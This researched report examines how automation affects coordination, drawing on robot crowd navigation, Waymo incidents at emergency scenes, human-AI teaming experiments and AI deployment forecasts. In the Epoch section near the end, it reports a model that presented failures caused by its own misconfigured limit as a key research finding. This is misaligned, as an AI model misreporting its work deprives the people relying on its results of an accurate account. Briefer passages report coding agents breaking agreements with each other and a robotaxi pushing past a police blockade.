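Trautman first tested the method on a video of people walking through a doorway in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planners received the same start and destination as a real pedestrian. The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels in length, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that used separate predictions. Because people in a recording can't react to a robot, the test showed only that the joint planner could anticipate the room they had made for the real pedestrian.

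Trautman then sent a real robot 6 metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A run counted as unsafe if Trautman had to stop it because a collision seemed imminent. The joint planners faced sparser crowds on average, so the last column gives estimates of how often each planner would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the separate planner.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, same mix of crowds |
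|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Expecting cooperation therefore seems to have halved the unsafe runs, which is less than the two-thirds reduction in the raw figures. It also mattered more than predicting individuals well, since the simpler joint planner had cruder predictions of each person than the separate planner did. The separate planner often avoided the crowd by sending the robot creeping along a wall, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely.

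Above 0.8 people per square metre, nearly shoulder to shoulder, even the better joint planner was unsafe in all five of its runs. People steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density.

Later methods have narrowed this gap. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, model the robot and pedestrians as players in a game, each with their own aims. The planner searches for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own plan, and it assigns probabilities to people's paths instead of predicting a single path. It matched human performance on recorded pedestrian data and ran on a four-legged robot among real people.

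In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times, often with about 10 people nearby, without colliding or freezing. A supervisor walked beside it holding a handle, so some visitors may have made way for the supervisor. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations like this do not report how dense the crowd was, which makes it hard to know whether they would succeed in denser crowds.

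This research is evidence that a machine can take part in some informal coordination without a record of every glance and nod, because it can infer from people's movements that they are making room. But as Sun and colleagues note, people and robots in these models cooperate only by watching one another. A driver who meets a fire engine in a narrow street may also have to understand a shout or a wave.

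### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, as officers in Bangkok had done for decades. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had cars across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

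Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed dark signals this way more than 7,000 times that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses, and these requests go to human support teams, according to IoT Insider. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

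On this account, the cars could usually handle a junction where the traffic lights were out, but remote staff couldn't answer their requests for help fast enough. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour. They would cope easily with 300, but if 900 arrived, 300 cars would be waiting after an hour. A power cut is especially hard on such a system because many cars request the same help at once. In 1992, exception messages sent to London's ambulance dispatchers also built up faster than staff could clear them.

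Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The company responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo did not say how often staff had corrected a car's intended move, so it is hard to judge how much the check had improved safety.

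The update also addressed only one cause of gridlock. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars clogged San Francisco streets around the holiday fireworks. Several ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

### Fire engines, ambulances and school buses

San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal reports of problems with driverless cars. A department spokesman told ABC7 that fire engines had ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. Stopping is often sensible, but here the crew needs the car to move. A human driver could see the problem, or the crew could shout at them to back up. Firefighters can scan a code on the Waymo to report that it is in the way, but the spokesman said this works only some of the time.

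A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that in June, Texas announced rules requiring driverless fleets to have licences and emergency response plans.

In a July letter to developers, the federal road safety regulator described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026). Some cars had driven into these scenes, and others had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA did not say how many incidents there were, so the letter can't establish how common they are or whether human drivers cause fewer of them per mile.

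These incidents have different causes. A car that drives past a flare has probably failed to recognise it or apply a rule, and better perception or software could fix that. The car that stops in front of a fire engine has recognised the siren but cannot work out, or be told, what the crew needs. Only the second failure clearly involves informal coordination.

School buses are an even clearer case of a broken rule because there is nothing to negotiate. American drivers normally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, federal regulators questioned Waymo about 19 cases in which Austin's school district said the company's cars had illegally passed a stopped bus. Some happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and the company then issued a recall to update it again.

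### How safe are the cars overall?

Despite these failures, driverless cars do a very large amount of ordinary driving. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month, it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (reported in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

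Waymo compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The totals below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | −82% |
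| Airbag deployed | About 435 | About 78 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |

Driverless cars seem to do especially well at junctions, which suggests that negotiating right of way is not too hard for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which collisions between vehicles at junctions fell more than any other type of crash.

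But a car can avoid crashes by waiting, and crash rates do not include the time that other people lose behind it. They also leave out most blocked ambulances, because companies have to report collisions to the federal government but not delays. The comparison covers only city roads that Waymo has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes. It also measures the cars together with their remote staff, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without that help.

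The effect on traffic flow is harder to judge. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, and these empty cars take up road space even when they drive perfectly. A fair comparison would need to measure the delay each driverless car causes at a blocked lane or a merge against the delay a human driver causes in the same place. The crash figures don't include these delays.

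### Will more data remove the remaining failures?

There is a good case that driverless cars will get better at negotiating right of way. Waymo describes its 270 million miles as more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. A situation that a person meets once in a lifetime would therefore have come up about 300 times for its cars, and at Waymo's early 2026 rate of over 4 million miles a week, it would come up more than four times a week. A software update can then reach every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told ABC7 that the city had seen improvements over the previous couple of years.

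However, some failures have persisted where Waymo has a lot of experience. Its cars had driven more than 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports that in November, four months after the regulator's letter, one of them was filmed in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

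The incident suggests that unfamiliar streets are only part of the problem. It can't show that the cars have stopped improving, because a growing fleet will have more incidents even if each car has fewer. Emergency scenes vary more than junctions do, and officers improvise, so data from a thousand fires may not cover what a crew wants at the next one. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, as happened during the power cut.

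Remote staff fill some of this gap. They can look through a car's cameras and advise it on a blocked lane or an officer's gesture, while the car normally keeps driving itself. This works well if requests are rare and come at different times, but less well if the car fails to detect that it needs help or a fire crew needs it to move within seconds.

If each new city started with fewer incidents and requests for help per million miles than the last, the cars would be applying what they had learned in earlier cities. If every city started at about the same rate and improved only slowly, the cars would probably be relearning how local drivers, police and fire crews deal with one another.

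## Does a more capable machine make a better teammate?

Experiments can show how a machine affects teamwork more clearly than real workplaces can, because researchers can replace one team member and keep everything else the same. In a video game experiment, teams collected less with a computer player that was better than nearly all human players, but they had caught up by the sixth one-minute round. In a slower task, making advertisements, each person produced more when working with an AI agent than with another person.

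### A better player joins the team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) used a Nintendo game called Dash and Dine, in which players have a minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. The players' characters share one small space and can crash into each other. The game has built-in computer players, so the researchers could easily replace a person with one.

*When AI Teammates Come on Board* (Kogut, Harvard Business Review, 2024) describes an experiment with 110 two-person teams. Each team played alongside another, and the researchers treated the four players as a firm. Everyone first played four rounds alone. People averaged 6.4 ingredients a round and the computer player averaged 7.5. Only 3 percent of people did better than the computer. The teams then played six rounds together, before the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the computer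 player and the teams played six more.

If a team's score were the sum of its members' solo scores, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients a round, and a person with the computer player would collect 13.9, or 9 percent more.

| Rounds after the change | Expected from solo scores | Actual difference from unchanged teams |
|---|---|---|
| First | +9% | −8% |
| Second to fifth | +9% | About −4% |
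| Sixth | +9% | About 0 |

Over the six rounds, each team with a computer player collected about three fewer ingredients than an unchanged team. The expected gain from a better player is only a rough guide, because players who do well alone may get in each other's way, but it suggests that the recovery was incomplete. By the last round, these teams were no longer performing worse, but they still weren't benefiting from the better player.

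The people who stayed on these teams also collected less individually. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that they were worse at anticipating others' movements and bumped into them more often. They trusted their team less and made less effort, and 84 percent of those surveyed preferred a human teammate, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. People may have collected less because the machine was hard to work with, because they were trying less, or both. The collisions suggest the first explanation, and the surveys suggest the second. A more predictable machine might prevent collisions without making people want to play with it more.

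The neighbouring team, which still had two human players, also did worse in the first round after the change, and its losses accounted for half of the firm's decline. An employer who measured only the team that received the machine would have missed those losses.

Teams of weak and average players lost the most after gaining a machine, while the best players' teams collected slightly more. This fits poorly with the idea that automation does harm by destroying the coordination that experts have built up, since the best teams should then have had the most to lose. However, even the best players had been teammates for only six minutes. They may have done better because they needed less attention for their own characters and could give more to the machine's.

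### Would a new person have done the same damage?

Because any newcomer can disrupt a team, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut planned to give a third of the teams a computer player, give another third a new person, and leave the rest unchanged (*Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, 2019).

The 8 percent fall comes from comparing teams that received the machine with teams that did not change, so it includes the disruption of adjusting to any newcomer. Dell'Acqua acknowledged in an interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025) that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption too. Kogut answered the same objection by saying that only the machine's arrival had disrupted the neighbouring team. This is evidence that the machine had an effect that a new person did not, but Kogut did not quantify the harm from a new person. The groups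 were also small, with about 18 firms each if the 55 firms were split evenly.

Perkowski and colleagues originally hoped to test more directly whether this kind of work depends on unspoken adjustments. Some players would keep the same partner for the first six rounds and so develop routines without discussing them. Others would change partners every round and have to talk more. The researchers predicted that a machine would do more harm to the teams with unspoken routines. Their published abstract emphasises differences in skill instead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable machine can disrupt coordination, but not that unspoken coordination is especially vulnerable.

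Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia used a game like Pong and matched the AI player's skill to that of the human players. Pairs of people still did better than a person paired with the AI, according to Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023). The people were better at understanding their partner and adjusting to help the team.

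### Learning conventions that nobody else uses

Nintendo designed its computer players for entertainment, so perhaps a machine trained for teamwork would do better. Researchers often test this with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. They can't stand in the same place, so in a narrow kitchen one can easily block the other.

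Game-playing agents are often trained through self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves. This works well in chess, where a stronger player is stronger against any opponent. But in a cooperative game, it can produce an agent that relies on conventions its human partner does not share.

Suppose the kitchen is a ring around a counter. Two cooks serve 10 soups if they walk round in the same direction, but only 2 if they keep meeting head-on. An agent trained with copies of itself always walks clockwise, as do the copies, so they serve 10 soups every time. The agent will average only 6 soups with people if half of them prefer to walk anticlockwise. A more cautious agent waits to see which way its partner goes and always serves 9, so it scores lower in training but works better with people.

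In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained a program to imitate human players of the game Overcooked, then paired it with different agents. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the imitation human they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The same pattern appeared with real people but was weaker, so results with simulated people may exaggerate the problem.

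The agents trained to play with the imitation human did better because they adapted to their partner, but this advantage could easily be lost. In a second test, a program planned its moves using a model of its partner. Planning helped only when that model was exact, and no employer will have an exact model of its staff.

### Training with unfamiliar partners

Later researchers tried to make agents less dependent on one set of conventions by training them with more varied partners. In Google DeepMind's Fictitious Co-Play method, an agent practises with many others that learned separately. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains that these partners include copies saved at different points in their training, so some are skilled and others are still beginners.

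Practice partners can vary in skill and still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where cooks can use onions or tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the agent's practice partners learned to make onion soup. When a person then tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. A person might dislike onions or want to cook something else, but the agent's training had not prepared it for a partner with any goal other than the highest score. This is a small version of the problem of unwritten goals, such as the signaller's wish to hold a train for a late connection.

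Another method, CoMeDi, trains agents to follow different conventions. It rewards each new agent for coordinating poorly with agents that follow the existing conventions, with a safeguard against agents that learn to sabotage their partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. The convention learned by ordinary self-play suited only about half of the situations where conventions mattered. People scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the CoMeDi agent, out of four, beat that score. The margin was barely statistically significant and came from a single kitchen, so it is weak evidence that the agent was better than an expert.

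Progress has continued with *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), which added adversarial training, where an agent practices with partners it finds difficult, and tested the result with 40 people in two of the hardest kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. It compared the new agent with five others, including the Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi agents, in games with 73 people, and reported that the new agent coordinated better with people it had never met.

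These agents learned to cope with unfamiliar partners by practising with enough different ones, without needing a record of human glances or favours. That weakens the case that machines can never coordinate informally, but Overcooked is much simpler than a workplace. An agent can see the whole kitchen, has only one partner, and can usually recover from a mistake in a few seconds.

### When people can talk to the machine

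Language-model agents can discuss a task and change the work themselves. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent. Both partners could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. The teams made 11,024 advertisements.

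| Measure | People working with AI, compared with people working together |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per worker | 50% more |
| Quality of text | Higher |
| Quality of images | Lower |
| Variety of advertisements | Lower |
| Messages sent per person | 62% more |
| Messages about the task | 25% more |
| Social and emotional messages | About 18% fewer |
| Work delegated to the partner | 17% more |
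| Direct edits to the text | 62% fewer |

The gain per worker does not mean that the teams with AI made more in total. If only people count as workers, and two people made five advertisements each, then one person with an AI would have made seven and a half. That is fewer than the 10 the two people made together, but it took half as many people. An employer would probably be pleased, since it could give the other person an AI too.

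Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about 5 million times. Better text led more people to click and keep reading the report, while better images lowered the cost of each click. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the two kinds of team produced similarly effective advertisements.

People seem to have managed the AI more than they collaborated with it. They gave it more instructions and suggestions, left more of the writing to it, and spent less effort on building rapport. Task-focused messages were associated with better advertisements, and social messages with worse ones. But Ju and Aral did not randomly assign how people talked, so teams may have sent more messages of sympathy because they were struggling. Rapport also has little time to help in a single session between strangers. A signaller who has been friendly to a colleague for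 years, by contrast, may get a warning that the colleague didn't have to give.

Other experiments with professional work give mixed results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Dropbox reports that individuals with AI matched pairs without it, and that pairs with AI came up with most of the very best ideas. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams checked whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without AI.

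In all three experiments, people could wait for a reply, read it and change their minds. They needed to coordinate, but rarely within seconds. The results are good for AI in offices, but they are much weaker evidence about control rooms.

### Several AI agents on one job

AI agents increasingly have to coordinate with one another too. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes each human worker as now having a team of agents. A team of agents can get more done than a single agent, but it can also do worse.

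In December 2025, researchers at Google and MIT published a comparison of single language-model agents with groups of agents organised in several ways. The groups did best when they could divide the work into independent parts. In financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time, a group with a coordinating agent did about 80 percent better than a single agent. But in a planning task where each step changed what was possible at the next, every type of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

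The researchers estimated that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently, compared with about 4-fold when a coordinating agent oversaw them. Colleagues in a control room catch one another's errors in a similar way, but here the checking was part of the official design. Even with this checking, the groups did poorly on the planning task, where the mistake seems to have been dividing the work.

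CooperBench, a test published in January 2026, gave pairs of coding agents different features to add to the same program. On average, the pairs succeeded about 30 percent less often than a single agent that did both jobs. Although the paired agents could message each other whenever they liked, they lacked common ground. Their messages were often vague or badly timed, they did not always do what they had agreed to do, and they misjudged each other's plans.

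No people were involved in these failures and the agents' messages were all in writing, so the failures can't be due to people disliking machines or to gestures that no system recorded. Coordination can evidently fail even when it leaves a complete record. The agents in both studies are now about a year old, and newer ones are much better at long software tasks. But better models also improve an agent working alone, so the gap between one agent and two may not have closed.

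One machine could also do the whole job, which is not an option for human teams. Box's player controlled three simulated junctions without coordinating with anyone, and a single program could do the same for many more. This is less useful where some of the parties must remain human, such as ambulance crews, pilots or pedestrians.

### From a game to a control room

The Super Mario experiment could overstate the harm in a real workplace, because its teams had only six minutes with the machine, whereas staff may have years to adapt and employers can redesign jobs around it. It could also understate the harm, because the players had hardly any shared habits to lose, while London's ambulance allocators had spent years learning where crews were likely to be.

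Playing on a screen may also change how people treat one another. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado and colleagues, 2025), 120 pairs of people drove either remote-controlled robot cars or virtual ones in the game of chicken, where each driver would rather the other gave way but both lose if neither does. Some drivers had automatic steering. Physical cars and automatic steering both improved performance, but physical cars did so by encouraging drivers to return favours, and automatic steering by making them more self-centred. Studies that use virtual games may therefore underestimate how much people normally accommodate one another, and how much less they could do so with a machine's help.

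The larger gap is that none of these experiments combines time pressure with open discussion, as control-room work does. In Super Mario and Overcooked, players affect one another within seconds but can't discuss a plan with the machine. In the advertising experiment, people could discuss anything but had no need to hurry. A railway controller has to talk to colleagues while the trains are moving, deal with cases that no one expected, and choose between passengers with conflicting interests. Good results in either kind of experiment therefore don't guarantee good results in a control room.

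A team's organisation also matters when the machine goes wrong. Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and colleagues (2025), in *How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures*, concluded from an experiment that self-managed teams may perform better, as may hierarchical teams that communicate more. In 1992, by contrast, the managers of London's ambulance service separated allocators from radio operators and discouraged conversation.

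Performance recovered in the game, as it did on San Francisco's Muni Metro, but not for the port operators whose equipment was still slow after several years. London's ambulance service abandoned full automation too soon for anyone to know whether its staff would have adapted. A learning period is also harder to accept in an ambulance service, where patients can't wait, than in the game, where a team loses only a few vegetables in the first rounds.

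## What do these cases imply for forecasts of AI deployment?

In the settings examined so far, what a system could do was a poor guide to when automation improved the service or how long people kept making the decisions, yet forecasts of AI deployment often start from what a model can do. San Francisco's Muni Metro recovered from its switch to automatic control within weeks, while London's ambulance service took more than three years to replace its failed dispatch system. These delays differ too much for a forecaster to apply a standard delay to other work, but the cases do suggest which facts about a workplace to look for.

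### Nine settings compared

In this table, automation counts as working well once it at least matched the method it replaced on the main performance measure. The dates are for the systems described earlier, and other places may have automated the same work sooner.

| Setting | First automated | Early result | Time until it worked well | What changed | Do people remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
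| Container ports | 1990s | Lower running costs, but often slower | Varies; two operators were still behind after several years | Staff training, closer integration with daily work | Yes, at gates and for exceptions |
| Bangkok junctions | 1985 (trials) | Better on one road, worse in a network | Unclear | Sensors and adaptive timings | Police have kept taking over |
| British rail junctions | Late 1980s | Useful on normal days, weak in disruption | Not measured | Better planning software | Signallers supervise |
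| San Francisco's Muni Metro | 1998 | Two weeks of severe disruption | About three weeks | Muni withdrew incompatible cars | Operators and dispatchers |
| London ambulance dispatch | 1992 | Abandoned after a day | Over three years, for a smaller system | Less automation, introduced more slowly | Dispatchers decide |
| Air traffic clearances | 2025 (simulator) | Failed the safety standard | Not yet | Revised rules raised other grades | Controllers decide |
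| Moving shelves at Amazon | 2012 | Worked | Early, with large gains after 2015 | New layout, better algorithms | People pick the goods |
| Picking at Amazon | 2015 (contest) | Far slower than people | Not yet by early 2025 | Better sensing, learned skills | People do most picking |
| Driverless taxis | 2020 | Few crashes, but trouble at emergency scenes | Early for crashes, not yet for emergencies | More driving data, software updates | Remote staff |

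People still do part of the work in all nine settings, but this is weak evidence that they always will, because anyone studying coordination problems will pick workplaces that still have people to coordinate. Lifts once had attendants, and telephone exchanges had operators who connected each call by hand. Machines replaced nearly all of these workers, so nobody now studies how they coordinate.

Nine cases would be too few to show how often automation lowers performance at first, even if they had been picked at random. If it had done so in three of nine randomly chosen workplaces, the true share among all workplaces could still be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. These nine are also not a random sample. London's ambulance failure, for example, is famous because it was so bad.

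A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Amazon's shelf-moving robots show that dense coordination does not always make automation fail, and the two port operators show that a slow start does not always end within a few years.

The column on what changed is probably the most useful to a forecaster. Better algorithms helped in several settings, but few improved through algorithms alone. Amazon also changed its warehouse layout, for example, and London's ambulance service reduced the computer's role. A forecast that considers only the next model will miss changes like these, which can bring deployment forward or limit what the machine does.

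### Ability, performance and adoption

"AI will take over ambulance dispatch by 2032" could mean that software will, in a test, choose ambulances as well as dispatchers do, that patients will get help sooner once services use it, or that most services will buy it. These can happen years apart, and not always in that order.

Claims about AI ability are usually narrower than they sound. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out dealing with other people, as well as most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

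Good test results may also fail to carry over to a workplace. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well when its developer validated it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who had already spotted the infection.

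Organisations sometimes adopt a machine before it outperforms people, and may have good reasons. Bangkok kept its signals partly to free officers for other duties, and ports buy automated cranes for lower running costs and fewer injuries. Sometimes organisations misjudge what the machine can do. Ford rehired about 300 veteran engineers after its AI tools failed to solve quality problems, according to *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* (Revell, 2026). Ford then came top of an industry survey of new-car quality for the first time in years. A Ford vice-president said the tools had lacked the training to replace the engineers, which suggests they failed more because of missing knowledge than lost teamwork.

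Adoption can also come long after a machine is good enough. Washington's Metro was still bringing back automatic operation 16 years after its 2009 crash, although the technology was not new. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that long delays are normal wherever a mistake could be dangerous.

An invented forecast shows how much it matters to keep the three apart. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that software will match ambulance dispatchers in tests by 2032. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that using it would improve the service. Most ambulance services would adopt it with probability 50 percent if it improved the service and 10 percent if it did not, perhaps to save money. The chance of widespread adoption is then

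0.9 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31

A forecaster who looked only at the software's ability would have given adoption a 90 percent chance. The numbers are guesses, but writing them down shows people where they disagree. Two forecasters who both give adoption a 31 percent chance may have very different opinions of the software.

### How much can coordination slow a job down?

Even if AI does most of a job much faster, the whole job may speed up by much less. Suppose a production planner works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them coordinating with colleagues. If AI makes the other 28 hours of work ten times faster and coordination still takes 12 hours, a week's work takes 14.8 hours, which is 2.7 times faster than before.

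The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (kc + (1 − c)/s)

where c is the share of time that went on coordination before automation, s is how many times faster the rest becomes, and k is the factor by which coordination time changes. If k is 1, this is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Coordination time | Rest of the job | Hours for a week's work | Speed-up |
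|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (12 hours) | 10 times faster | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Up by half (18 hours) | 10 times faster | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| Up by half (18 hours) | 1.2 times faster | 41.3 | 0.97 |
| Down by half (6 hours) | 10 times faster | 8.8 | 4.5 |

If coordination time rises by half and the rest of the job becomes only 1.2 times faster, the planner works slightly slower than before. The other work would have to become about 1.27 times faster for the planner to break even. With coordination time unchanged, the planner could work at most 3.3 times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly.

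OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use coding agents, likewise predicts that as automation progresses, the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. In the planner's case, coordination would rise from 30 percent of the work to 81 percent.

Coordination time could rise because people have to explain to a machine what a colleague would already know. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, people sent more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. But coordination time could also fall. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions, apparently because coding agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. This is a rare example of a machine replacing informal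 conversation between colleagues. It is unclear whether anything was lost, though the people who ran the sessions may also have used them to learn which problems were common.

The formula suits an office better than a control room. It adds up the time for each step as if the steps happened one after another, but a railway controller talks while the trains are moving. It also gives little weight to tasks that take little time. A radio message correcting an ambulance's location took a London dispatcher only seconds, so a time study in early October 1992 would have suggested little risk in removing such messages.

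### Evidence from AI research and software

AI companies now measure how much their agents speed up the companies' own research, so there are better figures for this work than for most. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better task selection may account for part of the gain.

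*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The subtitle of OpenAI's November report calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". The weakness here is technical, and nothing in these figures suggests that the agents failed because they could not talk to colleagues. A forecaster who blames every performance gap on informal coordination will misjudge how quickly some gaps can close.

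Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. The October test gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. One model set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

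*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models still did not meet the standard a month later. None of the six models did, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

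These cases suggest that adoption may come in jumps even if models improve smoothly. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability 95 percent, it will meet all 20 only 36 percent of the time. If the probability for each requirement rises to 99 percent, it will meet them all 82 percent of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others, but models can still appear not to improve for years to an employer who needs finished work, then become useful within one or two releases.

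Freelance work shows signs of such progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier models did. A freelancer usually works from a brief and hands over a finished file, so these results are better evidence about offices than about control rooms.

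METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has looked more directly at whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) scored tasks on 16 features that make work messy, including the need to coordinate in real time. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This supports forecasts of rapid deployment, but no task scored more than half the maximum for messiness, so the result is weak evidence about work as messy as ambulance dispatch.

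METR has since studied a whole organisation, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

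METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a favourable system comparison. Researchers at Anthropic have to agree on priorities and share computing power, yet the research process as a whole seems to have sped up. However, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. There was no control group, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

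Agents have done less well when they had to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. They had no human colleagues to coordinate with, so open-ended work can be hard for reasons other than coordination.

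Results from the wider software industry look more like the planner's. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Coordination may partly explain this, since programmers, testers and managers have to agree on what to release and when. But some of the extra code may have had little value, and some may belong to products not yet released. Tracking where finished code waits, and for whom, would help separate these explanations.

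### Will organisations or machines set the pace?

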